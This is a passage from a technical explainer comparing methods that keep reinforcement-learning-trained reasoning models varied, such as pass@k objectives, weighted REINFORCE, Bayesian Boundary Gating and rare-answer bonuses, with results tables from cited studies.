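The opposite error is also possible, because average entropy can barely change when solutions lose variety. In the GRPO run on the Countdown puzzle that Zhou and Li examined, the entropy of the opening choice among correct solutions fell from 1.59 to 0.76 nats, equivalent to a drop from about 4.9 equally likely openings to 2.1. Spread over 500 tokens, that loss would lower average entropy by less than 0.002. By comparison, the AceReason run at T = 0.85 raised average entropy by 0.12.

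Some methods target the entropy reward more carefully. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds high entropy both at forking tokens such as "however" and in passages where a model checks its work. The method gives extra credit to tokens where the model is uncertain, but caps the bonus so that correctness still determines the direction of the update. It is meant to encourage longer and deeper reasoning, which could mean more checking within one approach to a problem rather than more approaches.

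### Rewarding success in several attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes pass@1, which gives a small increase in any problem's success rate p a weight of 1. Training for pass@k instead weights that increase by k(1 − p)^(k−1), the derivative of pass@k with respect to p. The table shows this weight for k = 8, along with the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success.

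| Success rate p | Weight | Chance of a success in 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 99.6% |

Training on pass@8 therefore concentrates on problems the model solves occasionally and gives little weight to those it solves half the time. Within each problem, it gives every correct method the same weight, so it doesn't favor rare methods over common ones. It protects rare methods mainly by reducing further training on problems the model can already solve.

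*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) turns this objective into rewards for a group of rollouts. A correct rollout gets the highest reward, but a wrong one also gets credit if sets of k rollouts that include it often contain a correct one. With 16 rollouts and k = 8, the reward gap between correct and wrong rollouts is about four times as large as in ordinary training when one rollout succeeds, and almost disappears when eight do.

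They trained models on three kinds of task, including the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract pattern-finding. The table compares the results, in percent, of ordinary training and training for pass@8.

| Model and test | pass@1, ordinary | pass@1, trained for pass@8 | pass@16, ordinary | pass@16, trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
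| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and programming, training for pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4. An entropy bonus lowered pass@1 by a similar amount but raised pass@16 by less than 5 points, even at the best strength found in a search. Each figure averages three training runs. Some neighboring values look noisy, because an extra attempt with a fixed model can't add more than the one before, yet the ordinary Llama model's HumanEval score rises by only 0.1 points from one attempt to two and by 1.8 from two to four. The gains at pass@16 are much larger than this irregularity.

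On ARC-AGI-1, even pass@1 improved greatly because ordinary training had stalled. Walder and Karkhanis also tried starting with k = 8 and switching to k = 1 after 1,500 steps. This raised pass@k for every k above 1 without lowering pass@1.

### Objections to pass@k as an objective

*Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (Yu, 2025) argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a lack of exploration but may be a poor training objective. Training on pass@k only reweights the updates that ordinary training would make, and when every rollout fails, there is no successful answer to reinforce. At a success rate of 0.001, the weight is almost eight, but more than 99% of groups contain no success. Yu therefore recommends methods that explicitly encourage efficient exploration.

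The ARC-AGI-1 results partly address this objection, because reweighting can restart learning when successes are rare but not absent. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that using pass@k as the reward improves exploration, and that exploration and accuracy can reinforce each other. Neither result shows that a model can learn from problems it never solves.

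Training for pass@k can also lower pass@1. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pass@k Optimization Can Degrade Pass@1*, link this drop to interference between prompts. All problems share the model's weights, so an update that helps with a hard problem can make answers to others worse. Pass@k gives little weight to problems the model already solves reliably, so training does little to correct this damage until success rates on those problems have fallen.

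### Learning mainly from wrong answers

When every sampled answer in a group is wrong, GRPO makes no update. A method with a fixed penalty for wrong answers can still use the group to lower the probability of those answers.

In the earlier bandit with two good options and one bad one, rewarding good choices by 1 has the same average effect as penalizing bad ones by 1. However, rewards keep randomly shifting the odds between the good options after the mistakes have disappeared, while penalties produce no update once the learner samples only good options. Penalizing a wrong token also moves its probability mainly to alternatives that the model already gives a high probability. This avoids spreading probability over nonsense, which an entropy bonus can do, but it does little to make a very rare method more likely.

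In 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed weighted REINFORCE, which keeps the penalty for wrong answers but reduces the reward for correct ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues compared it with ordinary REINFORCE in their study of overtraining, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Relative to the base model, ordinary REINFORCE lowered pass@256 by 9.8 points on OlympiadBench and 8.5 on Minerva. Weighted REINFORCE lowered it by only 4.8 and 3.0 points, and still raised pass@1 by 10.0 and 14.5 points.

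### Stopping training on solved problems

Chen and colleagues address the remaining loss by asking which problems can still improve pass@k. In ordinary training, most updates went to problems the model had solved at least once in eight rollouts. As described earlier, such updates can barely raise pass@256 and often lower it.

A single success doesn't prove that a problem is solved, however. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% will occasionally produce a success in eight rollouts, although its pass@256 is only 40%. Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), the method Chen and colleagues propose, therefore treats p as uncertain. It starts by assuming that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, updates this after seeing m successes in n rollouts, and averages the pass@k weight over the result:

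u = k × Π (n − m + j) / (n + 1 + j), for j from 1 to k − 1

BBG multiplies each problem's update by u and skips the problem if u is very small. The main experiments set k = 16, which gives these weights for eight rollouts:

| Successes in 8 rollouts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.66 | 0.19 | skipped |

Most of the weight goes to problems for which the model produced no correct answer, where the update can only make wrong answers less likely. BBG therefore needs a method that learns from groups of answers that are all wrong, and Chen and colleagues combine it with weighted REINFORCE. The table also shows two simpler changes to weighted REINFORCE.

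| Model | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| Weighted REINFORCE, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| BBG | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

BBG kept the base model's pass@256 and most of the gain in pass@1. Early stopping and simple skipping gave much of the same benefit, so a developer can try them before adopting the full method. BBG saves some computation because it doesn't update on solved problems, but it still has to generate rollouts to identify them.

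BBG also raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems. The experiments used one model size and one training set. The scoring counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers matched, so a response could get credit for listing several guesses. The higher pass@256 also doesn't show that the model kept several methods for each problem, because one reliable method per problem would give the same result.

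*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that, when training makes a model specialize, every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k on some problems. On MATH-500, BBG's average score was above the base model's at every k tested, but an average can hide losses on individual problems. The paper trains no models and draws its evidence from published curves. It suggests reporting the largest loss at any k and how often the base and trained models' curves cross, both of which developers can calculate from results they already have.

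### Rewards for rare answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that a loss of diversity on solved problems can spread to unsolved ones. They compared all the rollouts from a GRPO run with an equal number of samples from the base model. GRPO solved new training problems faster at first, but eventually the base model had solved more. GRPO also produced fewer distinct final answers to problems it had never solved. Groups with no success provide no reward signal, so training on other problems must have changed those answers through the shared weights.

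Counting final answers is much easier than counting reasoning chains. Even in a large sample, the base model gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average. Song and colleagues therefore give each answer a bonus of 1/√N, where N is how many times the model has given that answer to the problem. The bonus helped the model solve more training problems but didn't consistently improve test results, perhaps because it kept rewarding wrong answers after the checker had rejected them.

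A revised version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns extra reward the first three times it appears and a penalty after the fourth. If all the answers in a group are correct, the method turns the bonus off. A "batch" method instead penalizes answers that repeat within the current group. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and three training runs, both methods beat GRPO on nearly every measure from pass@1 to pass@32. The first method, which tracks past answers, mainly helps a model find new solutions during training, while the batch method mainly keeps the finished model's answers varied.

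In the pen problem, however, chains A, B and C all give the answer 30, while the incorrect chain D gives 13. The basic bonus would be 0.58 for each of the three correct chains and 1 for D. C would get nothing extra for using a different method. Varied final answers are most useful when the model hasn't yet found the right one. If a problem has a single correct answer, they can't show whether the model can reach it in several ways.

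### Penalties that preserve the reference model's range

A penalty can also discourage a model from abandoning answers the reference model would give. The usual reverse KL penalty does this only weakly. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often and training reduces the use of one to 1%. The reverse KL divergence is then 0.64, and it never exceeds 0.69 even if the method disappears. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers, keeps growing as the method becomes rarer, from 1.61 at 1% to 6.2 at one in a million.

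According to Chen and colleagues, several recent training methods apply penalties of this kind only to problems that the model already solves often. This limit makes sense, because on a problem the reference model usually gets wrong, preserving its range of answers would also preserve its mistakes. Even with the limit, a solution method that was rare in the reference model would probably stay rare.

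A forward KL penalty isn't enough by itself to keep reasoning varied. Song and colleagues point out that the KL term in their version of GRPO in effect minimizes the forward divergence, yet their GRPO runs still lost variety. A stronger penalty might have preserved more variety, but it could also have slowed learning.

### What each change keeps varied

| Change | What it acts on | What it can miss |
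|---|---|---|
| Hotter rollouts, entropy bonuses and looser clipping | Tokens | Whether new wording leads to a new method |
| Pass@k objectives and BBG | Success on each problem | A second method for a solved problem |
| Learning mainly from wrong answers | Incorrect rollouts | Correct methods the model almost never uses |
| Rewards for rare answers | Final answers | Different methods that reach the same answer |
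| Range-preserving penalties | The reference model's distribution | Methods that were already rare |

None of these changes directly rewards a second correct method. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), which guides exploration during training, provides some of the closest evidence on methods because it measures the variety of equations as well as text. Varied equations are better evidence of different methods than varied wording, although a model can write the same method with different equations. In tests with two Qwen models, Guided-RLVR's rollouts were the most varied by both measures at every number of samples. It also had the best or tied-best pass@128 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, compared with GRPO, DAPO and modified versions of each.
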